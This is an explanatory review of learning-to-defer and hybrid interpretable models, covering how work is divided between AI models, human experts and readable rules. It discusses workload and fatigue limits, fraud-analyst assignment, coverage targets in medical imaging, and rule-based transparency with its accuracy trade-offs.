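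With such a model, a gate based only on accuracy never needs the rule, and the human share depends entirely on how the designer treats ties and small differences. Suppose there are two possible outcomes and the tolerance is 0.1. The rule then handles every case where it predicts the likelier outcome, which changes no predictions. It also handles cases where it predicts the less likely outcome, if the model gives the other outcome a probability of at most 55%. A human share of 80% could therefore consist almost entirely of cases where the rule and the model agree.

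If a person has extra information z, H(x) can exceed M(x) however good the model becomes, because more data and larger networks help the model make better use of x but don't give it z.

A gate can also learn to choose the model over a human who is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag trained a network on photographs with the mixture-of-experts loss of Madras and colleagues, using a simulated expert who was always right about some of the classes. The gate learned never to defer, because the network's loss on its training photographs fell towards zero while the expert's average loss stayed the same, making the network appear to be the better choice everywhere. A comparable network trained without an expert, though, was right about only 90.5% of new photographs. Fitting the gate on cases that the model hasn't trained on would reduce this problem.

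Crowding out matters less when data are scarce. With 2,000 training photographs and an expert who knew half the classes, Mozannar and Sontag's joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, while comparing confidence reached 62.3%. Data on rare diseases and new treatments may remain scarce for a long time.

If the model is more accurate everywhere and only accuracy matters, the gate should always choose the model. Preferring human judgement then requires a reason other than accuracy, such as the safety and tolerability that Pradier and colleagues mention. A guideline that avoids drug resistance, for example, could be less accurate than the model on the short-term HIV label and still be better for patients.

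## Fraud review and image reading when human time is limited

A model can apply a written guideline to ten thousand patients as easily as to ten, so a designer who prefers the guideline can raise the human share until accuracy starts to suffer. A person can review only so many cases in a day, and long sessions can lead to mistakes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, more than three times the usual 50. When the expert is a person rather than a guideline, the human share needs an upper limit, and the gate has to select the cases that most need that person's review.

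### What a limit on human time changes

When one person can review only a fixed number of cases, the best gate sends them the cases where their advantage over the model is largest. In the example with 100 patients, suppose an equally accurate doctor replaces the written rule and has time for ten patients. All ten should come from group C, where she is 10 points more accurate than the model. Accuracy then rises from 84.5% to 85.5%. Each additional patient adds a tenth of a correct answer until she has seen all 20 in group C. The next 50 add nothing, because she and the model are equally accurate in group A. A hospital that pays for her time and cares only about accuracy would stop at 20, although a free rule could handle 70 patients without losing accuracy.

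When several people review cases, sending each case to the person most likely to be right may give someone more cases than they can handle. Assigning cases one at a time to the best person still available avoids this, but it can use up the best person's time on cases that others could handle nearly as well. Suppose two analysts can each take one case. Analyst 1 is right with probability 0.95 on case A and 0.90 on case B, and analyst 2 with probability 0.90 on A and 0.60 on B. If the system assigns A first, analyst 1 gets A and analyst 2 gets B, for an expected 1.55 correct answers. Swapping the cases gives 1.80. The system can find the better assignment only by considering both cases together.

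### Nine simulated fraud analysts

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built such a system for reviewing bank account applications. They call it DeCCaF, short for "deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework". It has three parts:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that an application is fraudulent.
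2. A second model receives the application's features and an analyst's identity, and estimates the probability that this analyst will judge the application correctly.
3. A solver assigns a whole batch of applications, such as one day's work, to the analysts and the classifier.

Many learning-to-defer methods for teams need every expert's answer to every training case, and few companies have that data. The second model needs only one analyst's answer per application. It trains on the whole team's answers, so it can learn what makes an application difficult for everyone and then adjust for individual analysts.

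For each application i and option a, let A be 1 if the application goes to that option and 0 if it doesn't. The solver maximises

Σ P(correct | xᵢ, a) · Aᵢₐ

while giving each application exactly one option and each analyst exactly the number of applications they can handle. (The printed formula has "arg min", but the text describes a maximisation.) The company can change these numbers every day without retraining anything. For the same reason, Alves and colleagues train the classifier on all kinds of applications. A classifier trained jointly with the gate performs worst on the cases it expects to pass on, which becomes a problem when analysts are absent and it has to judge those cases itself.

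The paper uses a constraint-programming solver and reports no significant improvement from running it for more than 60 seconds. It warns that solution times grow exponentially with problem size. But the problem as written is a standard transportation problem, which ordinary linear programming solves exactly and efficiently. A more general solver would be useful if a company added other kinds of rules.

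In the main scenario, rejecting a legitimate application costs 0.057 times as much as accepting a fraudulent one, so one missed fraud is as bad as about 17.5 wrongful rejections. Rejection therefore has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 5.4%. Alves and colleagues build this into training by giving fraudulent applications a weight of 1 and legitimate ones 0.057. For an application with a 10% chance of fraud, the weighted classifier should output 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.057) = 0.66, so it rejects the application.

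This weighting selects the option with the lowest expected cost for a single application, but the published formula seems to omit a step needed for a whole batch. The expected cost of a decision is the weighted probability of error multiplied by the average weight of such an application. That average is 0.53 if the chance of fraud is 50% and 0.076 if it is 2%. If an analyst improves the weighted probability of a correct answer by 10 points, the expected cost falls about seven times as much for an application with a 50% chance of fraud as for one with a 2% chance, but the formula counts the two gains equally. Multiplying each term by the average weight would correct this and might reduce costs further.

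The tests used a public dataset of one million synthetic applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, modelled on real ones. A separate model first flagged suspicious applications, and the system assigned only these alerts. The nine analysts were also synthetic. Each analyst's probability of error depended on the application's features and the flagging model's score. The training data contained about 2,900 answers from each analyst.

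The main rival method trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each analyst, which extends Verma and Nalisnick's approach to cover teams. It sends each alert to the analyst with the highest score, or to the next highest if that analyst is at capacity. The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud costs 1.

| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a wrongful rejection | Classifier only | Random assignment | Separate classifiers | DeCCaF |
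|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF cost 18% to 31% less than the classifier alone and 6% to 15% less than the separate classifiers. In the two main scenarios, with a rejection cost of 0.057, random assignment achieved at least half of the saving over the classifier. That part of the saving reflects the quality of the synthetic analysts, because the researchers generated each one to cost less, on average, than rejecting every alert. The rest comes from choosing the right analyst for each alert.

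DeCCaF's advantage over the separate classifiers could come from modelling the team jointly, assigning the batch as a whole, or both, because the comparison changes the two at once. In the first scenario, DeCCaF was no better than random assignment. In that scenario and the other one with the lowest rejection cost, the models of human reliability ranked the analysts' chances of being right less accurately than random guessing would. An optimal assignment based on poor reliability estimates may be no better than an arbitrary one.

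Each analyst received about a tenth of the alerts, as did the classifier, so the human share was about 90% throughout. The results therefore show how to divide alerts among analysts, but not what share should go to analysts rather than the classifier.

Alves and colleagues also warn that if the system sends the hardest alerts to the best analyst, her measured accuracy will fall, and a manager who compares analysts by accuracy may penalise her. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen alerts. This would allow fair comparisons and provide new data on the analysts' reliability, which can change over time.

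### Setting the human share for image reading

A hospital may want to decide in advance that people will look at, say, 60% of its images. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, train a gate to meet such a target. For each image, the gate chooses between the model alone, one of several people alone, and the model combined with one of these people. They define "coverage" as the fraction of images that the model handles alone, so the hospital's target would be a coverage of 40%. Combined decisions count toward the human share because they also take up a person's time.

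Training minimises the average loss of the available options, weighted by the gate's outputs. People usually have the lower loss in these tasks, so without a limit the gate would use them for almost everything. The researchers therefore require the gate's average output for the model alone to be at least ε, which limits the soft human share to 1 − ε. They add a penalty to the loss:

β · [max(0, ε − average output for the model alone)]²

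Suppose ε is 0.4 and the average is 0.3. The penalty is 0.01 when β is 1, and 1 when β is 100. Increasing β during training gradually forces the gate to meet the target. A small shortfall can remain. If moving work to people would lower the loss at a rate of 0.2 per unit of human share, training with β = 100 settles 0.001 below the target. If β grows too quickly, the penalty dominates before the gate has learned which experts to use. Accuracy at high human shares was notably worse with the fastest growth setting tested.

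The limit applies to the gate's average output, but the system acts on the option with the largest output. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists the gate's outputs for five galaxy images at a target human share of 60%. The outputs for the model alone are 0.40, 0.20, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.80, which average 0.29. But the model alone is the top choice for only one image, so people take part in 80% of the decisions. Five images chosen as illustrations can't show how far the two measures differ overall, but a hospital planning staff hours should count actual referrals.

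A simpler way to reach a target human share of 60% is to train the gate once and send people the 60% of test images with the highest deferral scores. Zhang and colleagues object that a clinic usually can't wait for all of its images before deciding about the first. They also show that gates trained for human shares of 40% and 80% produce quite different accuracy curves when used this way, so a researcher could report whichever looks best. A clinic could avoid the wait by choosing a threshold on earlier images and applying it to new ones as they arrive. The curves for Preferential Mixture-of-Experts may also depend on which trained gates were used, since they came from varying the threshold on those gates.

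Three of the six datasets contain recorded answers from real people: pathologists judging colon tissue, annotators classifying images of mouse bone, and readers looking for cloudy areas in chest X-rays. The other three use synthetic experts. The researchers report that their method was the most accurate at every level of human involvement they tested. To compare it with versions that had parts removed, they averaged accuracy over all levels from 0% to 100%. On the bone images, the full method averaged 85.3%, compared with 84.5% when the gate could not choose a person alone and 84.1% when it could not combine a person with the model. Individual annotators were right 84% to 86% of the time, so the full method was on average about as accurate as one annotator while using less human time. These averages don't measure accuracy at the particular level of involvement a hospital has the staff time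 for.

A program produced the reference answers for training by combining the experts' answers with the classifier's predictions. When no independent diagnosis exists, a person's measured accuracy partly reflects how often they agree with colleagues, so an expert who notices something the others miss would count as wrong.

Adding experts helped only while they contributed new skills. In a test on everyday photographs, each synthetic expert was reliable for about a third of the categories. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers added a third expert and soon levelled off, although they tested up to 50.

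In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) build workload limits into expectation-maximisation, which calculates each expert's responsibility for each case. Their method also allows for missing answers, so each person needs to label only some of the training images. The team tested it on images including chest X-rays and images of bone disease, according to AlphaGalileo's press release *Optimising Human–AI collaboration to reduce clinical workload and improve cancer diagnostic accuracy*.

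A limit on average responsibility does not have to reduce a person's work evenly. Suppose a doctor's responsibility is 0.9 for half of the cases and 0.6 for the other half, and the model has the rest. Her average is 0.75, and the hospital wants it to be 0.5. The smallest adjustment, by the usual statistical measure, multiplies the ratio of her responsibility to the model's by the same factor in every case. Here the factor is 0.27, which lowers her responsibilities to 0.71 and 0.29, so she loses less work where her advantage is greater.

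### Several limits at once

A clinic may have to respect a fairness rule as well as a limit on staff time. Suppose a doctor can review 20 of 100 patients, who belong to two groups of 50. She is more likely than the model to be right for 20 patients in each group, by 12 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second. For the other 60 patients, she and the model are equally accurate. If time is the only limit, she should review the 20 patients in the first group for whom she is more accurate, which adds 2.4 correct answers on average. If both groups must receive equal shares of her time, she should review ten such patients from each, which adds 2.0, or 0.4 fewer than without the fairness rule.

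The gate can satisfy both limits by assigning a penalty to each. For example, the penalty could be 10 points for the doctor's time, plus 2 points for patients in the first group and minus 2 for those in the second. The gate then refers a patient if the doctor's advantage is at least 12 points in the first group or 8 in the second. More patients meet these thresholds than the doctor can see, so the gate picks ten from each group at random. A third limit would add another penalty to the sum.

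In *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, Charusaie and Samadi (2024) extend the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, to derive the best gate for general combinations of such limits. A clinic can set the weight on each limit after training, using cases with known outcomes. If a doctor is on leave, it recalculates the weights without retraining its models, whereas a penalty used during training requires a new model for each target. But with weights set after training, the model does not specialise in the cases it will keep, and errors in the estimated probabilities affect every decision.

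### When routing changes the person

The proof of the optimal gate in learning to defer assumes that the choice for one case doesn't affect any other. Fatigue breaks this assumption, because each case a person handles can make their next answer less reliable. FALCON, the system in Zhang and colleagues' fatigue study, lets the gate take into account how many cases the person has already handled in the session.

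They model a person's accuracy as a brief rise while the person warms up, followed by an S-shaped decline. After the peak, accuracy at a workload of n cases is

w(n) = b + (p − b) / (1 + e^(k(n − m)))

where p is peak accuracy, b is the level it declines to, m is the midpoint of the decline and k is its steepness. One of their example curves has p = 1, b = 0.7 and k = 0.1. In a session of 100 cases its midpoint is 37.5, so accuracy is 96% after 20 cases and 73% after 60.

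Suppose a model is correct on 80% of cases and all cases are equally hard. The person is more accurate than the model when rested but less accurate after about the 44th of 100 cases, so accuracy is highest when the person handles about 44% of them. Preferring human judgement beyond that share would lower accuracy.

If cases differ in difficulty, the gate should save the person's attention for the cases where it helps most. Suppose the person has handled 38 cases and will receive 20 more whatever happens. Sending an extra case now would move each of those 20 one place further down the curve and lose a total of w(38) − w(58), or 0.11 correct answers. The extra case is therefore worth sending only if the person is at least 11 percentage points more likely than the model to be right about it.

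FALCON learns such trade-offs by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many sequences of decisions and adjusts towards those with more correct answers. Lower and upper limits keep the human share in a chosen range, such as 55% to 65% for a share of about 60%. During training, the penalty for deferring grows if the share is too high, and a reward for deferring grows if it is too low. A designer who prefers human judgement could use the lower limit to guarantee a minimum share.

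The table gives each method's accuracy on a set of everyday photographs, averaged over all human shares, after training on the given fatigue pattern.

| Simulated fatigue | Best older method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| Normal | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Rapid | 67.4% | 72.4% |

The gain grew from 0.8 to 5.0 points as fatigue set in faster. Mixing the person and the model outperformed both when fatigue was normal or rapid, but with little fatigue it was no better than using the better of the two alone. Giving an older method a memory of past decisions, without the new training objective, improved accuracy when the human share was low but reduced it when the share was high, so memory alone doesn't explain the gain.

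All the human answers in these tests were simulated with the formula. Each was correct with probability w(n) whatever the image showed, and every image was equally tiring. The researchers also simulated answers about colon tissue using a decline measured in radiologists, whose recall on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best. This makes the assumed rate of fatigue more plausible, but nobody has shown that the gate improves the decisions of real people who are tired.

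People's answers can also depend on what they know about the routing. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) tested participants on wildlife conservation images that a model had deferred. Telling participants that the model had deferred, without revealing its prediction, significantly improved their accuracy. A gate trained on answers people gave without this message may therefore underestimate their accuracy in a finished system that includes it. If the system also displayed the model's prediction, a designer would need to measure people's accuracy again.

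Reliability estimates can also become outdated when fraudsters change their methods, and a gate may then misjudge both the classifier and the analysts. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, propose switching between deferral policies. Their two methods estimate how much of the uncertainty more data could reduce, and use that estimate to choose a policy. For example, a system could use its estimates of each analyst's skill to assign familiar kinds of fraud, and a simpler rule to assign unfamiliar ones. The researchers report that both methods outperformed existing ones and gave better-calibrated probabilities in fraud detection tests that allowed for capacity limits and unequal error costs.

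## Hybrid rule models and readable gates

A hospital whose doctors have no time for more cases may still want decisions that its staff can read and check. Hybrid interpretable models serve this purpose by combining a short set of rules with a black box, a model too complex for people to follow. The rules decide the cases they cover, and the black box decides the rest. The fraction of cases that the rules decide is the model's transparency. The designer prefers the rules because people can read them, although a program learns them from data.

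### Rules that replace part of a black box

Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, starts with a trained black box and searches for rules that can take over some of its cases. The search minimises

error + θ₁ · (number of rules) − θ₂ · transparency

The error is the fraction of cases the whole system gets wrong, θ₁ is the penalty for each rule, and θ₂ is the reward for transparency. Suppose θ₁ is 0.002 and θ₂ is 0.1, and a new rule would take over 10% of the cases. If the rule raises the error by 0.5 percentage points, the objective changes by 0.005 + 0.002 − 0.01 = −0.003, which is an improvement, so the rule is worth adding. If the error rises by a full percentage point, the objective gets worse by 0.002, and the black box should continue to handle those cases.

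Ignoring the penalty per rule, a rule is worth adding whenever the black box's accuracy advantage on the cases the rule would take over is smaller than θ₂. θ₂ is therefore equivalent to the tolerance t in learning to defer.

One of Wang's examples predicts heart disease in three steps:

1. Predict disease if the patient is under 35 with a maximum heart rate of at least 178. Also predict disease if the patient has a cholesterol level of at least 234, a heart scan code other than 3 (normal) and a vessel count of at least 1.
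2. Otherwise, predict no disease if the patient is over 40 and the chest pain type is not 4.
3. Otherwise, use the black box.

A 52-year-old woman with type 2 chest pain, a cholesterol level of 250, a scan code of 7 and a vessel count of 1 meets the second condition in step 1, so the model predicts disease. She also meets the condition in step 2, but step 1 has priority. With a vessel count of 0, she would reach step 2, and the model would predict no disease. If her chest pain were also type 4, no rule would apply and the black box would make the prediction.

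The rules here are both the gate and the expert for the cases they cover, because a case goes to the black box only if no rule covers it. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) adds a version that uses a linear model instead of rules. Its rule-set version penalises the total number of conditions instead of the number of rules, because a rule with many conditions can fit a handful of training cases perfectly and then fail on new ones.

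### Learned rules that no expert would write

In the standard coding of the heart disease data, type 4 chest pain means the patient has no chest pain. Step 2 therefore predicts no heart disease for many people over 40 who do have chest pain. This may fit the records of patients whom doctors had already selected for heart tests, but a cardiologist would be unlikely to teach it as a guideline.

Wang's rules for medical crowdfunding are even odder. They predict whether a campaign will fail, defined as raising less than 10% of its target. As printed, they predict failure for every campaign launched in June or before the 18th of any month. Another rule, for launches before the 6th that meet two other conditions, is redundant because the rule about the 18th already covers them. The table may have lost a condition in printing, but a reader can at least see the problem and ask about it.

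Wang's method learns its rules from data, which is the main difference from a mixture that prefers human rules, such as treatment guidelines based on clinical trials. Learned rules contain only patterns that help predict the labels, including patterns that depend on how the data were collected. Experts could review the rules, as clinicians did in Gennatas and colleagues' study, but Wang's method does not include this step.

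Learned rules can help a weak model. *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (2025) describes adding learned rules to several kinds of model on medical datasets. On autism screening data, the accuracy of a support vector machine, a type of classifier, rose from 72.6% to 94.0%. Random forests and nearest-neighbour models gained little on some datasets. The large gain probably reflects the support vector machine's low initial accuracy more than a general advantage of hybrids.

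### How much transparency is free

Wang measured how many cases the rules could take over without losing accuracy compared with the black box alone. She used three kinds of black box, each built from many decision trees, on the first four datasets and a neural network on the restaurant reviews.

| Task | Cases | Black-box accuracy | Highest transparency at no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of juvenile exposure to violence | 4,023 | 90–91% | 61–82% |
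| Credit card default | 30,000 | 82% | 89–91% |
| Reoffending after prison | 11,645 | 69–74% | 65–82% |
| Readmission of diabetes patients | 100,000 | 64% | 10–26% |
| Positive or negative Yelp review | 1,000 | 76% | 43% |

No hybrid in the table used more than five rules. On the juvenile data, a single rule covered 78% of the cases. It predicted the negative outcome for anyone who answered yes to none of three survey questions, such as whether a relative or friend had ever attacked them with a weapon.

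A model can therefore have high transparency while all its difficult decisions remain in the opaque part. If an outcome is rare, one readable rule that predicts its absence for most people can match a black box on those people, because the black box also predicts its absence. On the juvenile data, accuracy stayed almost flat up to a transparency of about 70% and then fell quickly.

The figures are also somewhat optimistic. Wang trained many hybrids with different values of θ₁ and θ₂, and appears to have picked the most transparent one that matched the black box on the test data. That choice would favor hybrids that matched it partly by luck.

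In the crowdfunding application, transparency did reduce accuracy. A neural network was 96% accurate, and a hybrid with a transparency of 82% was 77% accurate. If the network was right 96% of the time on the cases it handled in the hybrid, the rules were right about 73% of the time. But the network used data from the campaign's first week, such as the number of donors, while Wang restricted the rules to information available at launch. The 19-point gap therefore reflects both the use of readable rules and the fact that they predicted a week earlier.

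### Different hybrids that give the same answers

When the rules and the black box agree on some group of cases, either can decide them. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, illustrate this with four hybrids that agree on every possible case but assign different regions to the rules. No amount of test data could show that one of these hybrids predicts better than another. The two experts in group A of the 100-patient example were also equally accurate, but they could be wrong about different patients.

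A designer who values transparency would simply choose the hybrid with the largest region. Ferry and colleagues suggest another criterion, which is how well each choice of region lets the two components learn from limited data. They derive an upper limit on the probability that a hybrid with no training errors will be wrong about more than a fraction ε of new cases:

B = |H_c| · ((1 − C)e^(−ε) + C)^M + |H_s| · (C·e^(−ε) + 1 − C)^M + (1 − |H_c|) · C^M + (1 − |H_s|) · (1 − C)^M

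C is the transparency, M is the number of training cases, |H_s| is the number of possible rule sets and |H_c| is the much larger number of possible black boxes. The formula assumes that a perfect hybrid exists and that the designer knows which region its rules should cover.

For example, suppose there are 300 training cases, 1,000 possible rule sets and a million possible black boxes, and that ε is 0.1.

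| Transparency | Upper limit on the probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3.1 |
| 40% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.45 |
| 60% | 8.8 |

A limit above 1 is useless, since no probability can exceed 1. At a transparency of 20%, only about 60 training cases fall in the rules' region, too few to eliminate all the bad rule sets. At 60%, the black box has only about 120 cases, too few to eliminate the bad models among a million candidates. The limit is lowest in between, at what Ferry and colleagues call the "sweet spot". In their own example, with decision trees as the readable models, a more complex black box moved the sweet spot towards lower transparency, and more training data moved it towards higher transparency.

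They call the bound loose because its proof repeatedly adds up the failure probabilities of all the candidate models, as if no two could fail on the same data. They advise readers to take the exact position of the sweet spot "with a grain of salt" and to find the best transparency by experiment.

The bound also gives no theoretical reason to expect a hybrid to predict better than its black box alone. At zero transparency, the formula becomes 1 + |H_c| · e^(−εM). The 1 is there because the rules have no training cases, but they would also have no new cases to get wrong, so it can be dropped. The remaining term is the standard bound for a black box alone, provided that a perfect black box exists. In the example, it is about 0.0000001, far below the 0.03 of the best hybrid in the table. The sweet spot is still a reason for a designer to try several levels of transparency.

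### Training the black box before or after the rules

Wang's method trains the black box before searching for rules. The search therefore has access to every mistake the black box makes on the training data, and it can add rules that correct some of them. A company can also use the method to make an existing model more transparent without retraining it.

Ferry and colleagues propose the opposite order, learning the rules first and then training the black box mainly on the cases the rules do not cover. Training on those cases alone might leave the black box with too little data when transparency is high, so they keep all the training cases but give the uncovered ones a weight e^α times as large. A mistake on an uncovered case then counts 2.72 times as much as one on a covered case when α = 1, and 7.39 times as much when α = 2.

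They tested values of α from 0 to 10 on three datasets. In 93% of the experiments with one kind of black box, setting α to 2 improved the black box's test accuracy on the cases it had to decide. The largest gain was 2.27 points, at a transparency of 95%. At very high transparency, too large an α could make the black box overfit.

When the rules are learned first, the learning method needs to account for the cases left to the black box. Some cases have identical features but different outcomes, so no model can get all of them right. A program that looks only for the most accurate rules will leave these cases to the black box. Ferry and colleagues compared such a program with a version that counts the errors the leftover cases would make unavoidable. Both had a transparency of about 80% on the same employment data. The black box's accuracy was 60.4% with the first version and 71.9% with the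 second, and the whole system's accuracy was 71.7% and 73.7%, respectively.

### Guaranteeing a minimum transparency

In Wang's method, the designer can influence transparency only through the reward θ₂. The search starts with no rules and adds or removes one at a time. It sometimes accepts a worse set of rules to avoid getting stuck, so two runs with the same settings can end with different rules. When Ferry and colleagues varied the reward on a dataset of personal incomes, transparency jumped at one point from zero to about 50%.

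A shortcut in the search may also discard useful rules. Wang excludes any rule for the positive outcome that covers less than a fraction θ₁ of the cases. Suppose θ₁ is 0.1 and θ₂ is 0.5, and the black box misses a disease in 8 of 100 patients, and those 8 share a feature. A rule that catches them would lower the error by 0.08 and add a transparency reward of 0.04, for a total benefit of 0.12, which exceeds the penalty of 0.1 for adding the rule. But the search would exclude the rule because it covers only 8% of the patients.

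Pan, Wang and Hara (2020) tried to give users more control with companion rule lists, which are ordered lists where the user can insert the black box after any rule. A list of three rules yields three hybrids of increasing transparency. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that training maximises the area under the curve of accuracy against transparency, and so judges all the hybrids together. Training still relies on a random search. Ferry and colleagues found that users who wanted a transparency of at least 50% on COMPAS, the dataset of criminal defendants, would have had to accept about 75% in half of the runs.

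Their own system, HybridCORELS, takes the minimum transparency as a fixed requirement. It builds on CORELS, which uses a method called branch and bound to find the best possible list of rules. CORELS extends lists one rule at a time and calculates the best score that any extension of a list could reach. If that score is worse than one it has already found, it discards the list and all its extensions.

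For example, suppose there are 1,000 training cases and each rule adds a penalty of 0.001 to a list's score. A list of two rules makes 60 errors, and 20 more errors are unavoidable among the cases it leaves over because some cases with identical features have different labels. Any longer list that begins with these two rules must have an error of at least 0.080 and a penalty of at least 0.003, so its score is at least 0.083. If the program has already found an acceptable list with a score of 0.080, it can skip all of these longer lists. HybridCORELS searches in the same way but saves a list as its best so far only if the list covers the required fraction of the training cases.

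This reverses Preferential Mixture-of-Experts, which fixes the loss and maximises use of the preferred expert. HybridCORELS fixes the minimum use and minimises a combined penalty on errors and rules. It also includes a reward for transparency, too small to outweigh a single error, that breaks ties between otherwise equal lists. This tie-break is a preference for transparency with a performance margin of zero.

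When the search has no lists left to examine, the result is provably the best, but this certificate has limits:

- It covers only the training data and the candidate rules, of which Ferry and colleagues supplied at most 300 per dataset.
- If the black box comes first, the rules are the best for that particular black box. If the rules come first, the certificate assumes that the black box will then get every remaining case right, apart from the unavoidable errors.
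- If the program runs out of time or memory, it returns its best list so far without a certificate. The experiments allowed one hour and 8 gigabytes for each search.

### Accuracy at different levels of transparency

The table gives the accuracy of individual hybrid models that Ferry and colleagues printed as examples. The employment data cover 203,358 people in Texas, and the task is to predict whether each person has a job. For COMPAS, the task is to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years.

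| Dataset | Method | Transparency | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Hybrid rule set | 64.3% | 72.8% |
| Employment | Companion rule list | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| Employment | HybridCORELS, black box first | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| Employment | HybridCORELS, rules first | 70.1% | 74.0% |
| Employment | HybridCORELS, rules first | 80.2% | 73.7% |
| COMPAS | HybridCORELS, rules first | 42.7% | 68.1% |

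The researchers chose most of the employment examples for their high test accuracy, so differences of a few tenths of a point are not a good reason to prefer one method over another. In their fuller comparison, which averages results over five random splits of the data, HybridCORELS could reach about 70% transparency with the same accuracy as the black box on both the employment and income data. Its rules-first version did worse than the older methods only on the employment data at transparencies above 85%.

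On COMPAS, hybrids that learned the rules first were more accurate at intermediate transparency than the black box alone. The hybrid in the table has three rules. Two predict no reoffending for people aged 30 or over, one for those with no earlier crimes and the other for those with one to three. The third predicts reoffending for people aged 24 to 30 with more than five earlier crimes. Ferry and colleagues attribute the improvement to regularisation, saying that the rules keep the black box from fitting noise in part of the data. The improvement appeared mainly in one of three datasets and with one order of training, and Ferry and colleagues leave explaining this to future work.

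A readable rule can also be unreliable. In the most transparent employment hybrid, one rule predicts that older native-born people have no job and is right 64.5% of the time. Another, for people with a high school diploma and no disability, is right 60% of the time. Users who see only the overall accuracy of 73.7% would not know that these rules are much less reliable, so each rule should come with its own accuracy.

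### Who gets a readable decision

The same hybrid also predicts that older women have no job, and its rules cover some groups more than others. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, measure this unevenness as the difference between the highest and lowest group transparency. If the rules decide 80% of cases in one group and 50% in another, the disparity is 30 points, even if the predictions are equally accurate for both.

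Tests of four methods on three datasets showed substantial disparities at intermediate transparency. Adding a disparity limit to the exact methods reduced the disparities considerably, with little effect on accuracy or the number of rules.

Many hybrids are about equally accurate, but one may give a person a readable decision while another sends the same person to the black box. They also measured how arbitrary this assignment is for each person, using 1 − 2|f − ½|, where f is the fraction of good hybrids whose rules cover the person. The measure is 0 if all or none of them cover the person and 1 if exactly half do. For someone whom nine of ten hybrids cover, it is 0.2. They found that some people's assignment to the black box was arbitrary in this sense. The only reason such a person gets no explanation may be that training happened to end at one hybrid instead of another.

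### Readable gates and readable experts

A hybrid rule model is readable only where its rules apply. Ferry and colleagues suggest that a committee of specialists could check the black box's decisions, which would take less time if the rules covered more cases.

In some other mixtures, people can read the gate but not the experts, while in others they can read both, at least in principle. *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail et al., 2023) is an early example of such work. Chatterjee and colleagues describe its aim as dividing work among experts so that people can understand the division as a whole.

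InterpretCC, the model in *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts* (2024), lets people define the experts without supplying any answers. They sort the features into named groups, or let a large language model do so, and each group has its own neural network. The gate activates only some of the networks for each case, so a teacher might see, for example, that the prediction for a student at risk of failing a course used the features about regular study but not those about quiz results. Another version selects individual features instead of groups.

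*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on InterpretCC, points out that these explanations are accurate because the model uses the gate's choices directly in its predictions. But they show only which information the model used. A neural network still turns the features in an active group into a prediction, and the gate does not show whether irregular study raised or lowered the student's chances.

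The table compares InterpretCC with a neural network that has no such gates. The figures for the four education datasets (abbreviated as in the source) are balanced accuracies, which are averages of the accuracy on each class.

| Dataset | Opaque network | Gate selects features | Gate selects named groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP (education) | 82.8% | 90.8% | 84.9% |
| Geo (education) | 73.0% | 71.9% | 81.6% |
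| HWTS (education) | 73.9% | 82.9% | 78.3% |
| VA (education) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 72.1% |
| Breast cancer | 89.7% | 78.2% | 94.9% |

Grouping the features improved accuracy on four of the five datasets, but the last column has an advantage because it reports the best of several variants. On the DSP data, the spread between runs was 7.6 points, much larger than the gain of 2.1. The type of gate also mattered on the breast cancer data, where selecting individual features lowered accuracy by 11.5 points and selecting groups raised it by 5.2.

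The thesis also includes a user study, which it describes as the first known study of how people perceive models that are interpretable by design. It notes that whether people can act on InterpretCC's explanations depends on how they define the groups. A group that mixes things a teacher can change with things she can't would be less useful, even if the predictions were equally accurate.

Chatterjee and colleagues designed their mixture to be readable throughout. The gate is linear, with one list of weights per expert. The mixture has three kinds of expert. Shallow decision trees apply two or three tests in a row. Linear support vector machines draw a flat boundary between classes. Quadratic discriminant analysis models how the features vary together within each class and draws a curved boundary. The next table compares the mixture's accuracy, at the better of two tree depths, with that of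 a random forest.

| Dataset | Random forest | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 78.9% | 85.0% |
| Iris flowers | 94% | 95% |
| Rice varieties | 92% | 93% |
| Gym (control task) | 94% | 94% |
| Congressional votes | 96% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 94% | 92% |
| Wine chemistry | 99% | 94% |
| Sonar signals | 80% | 73% |

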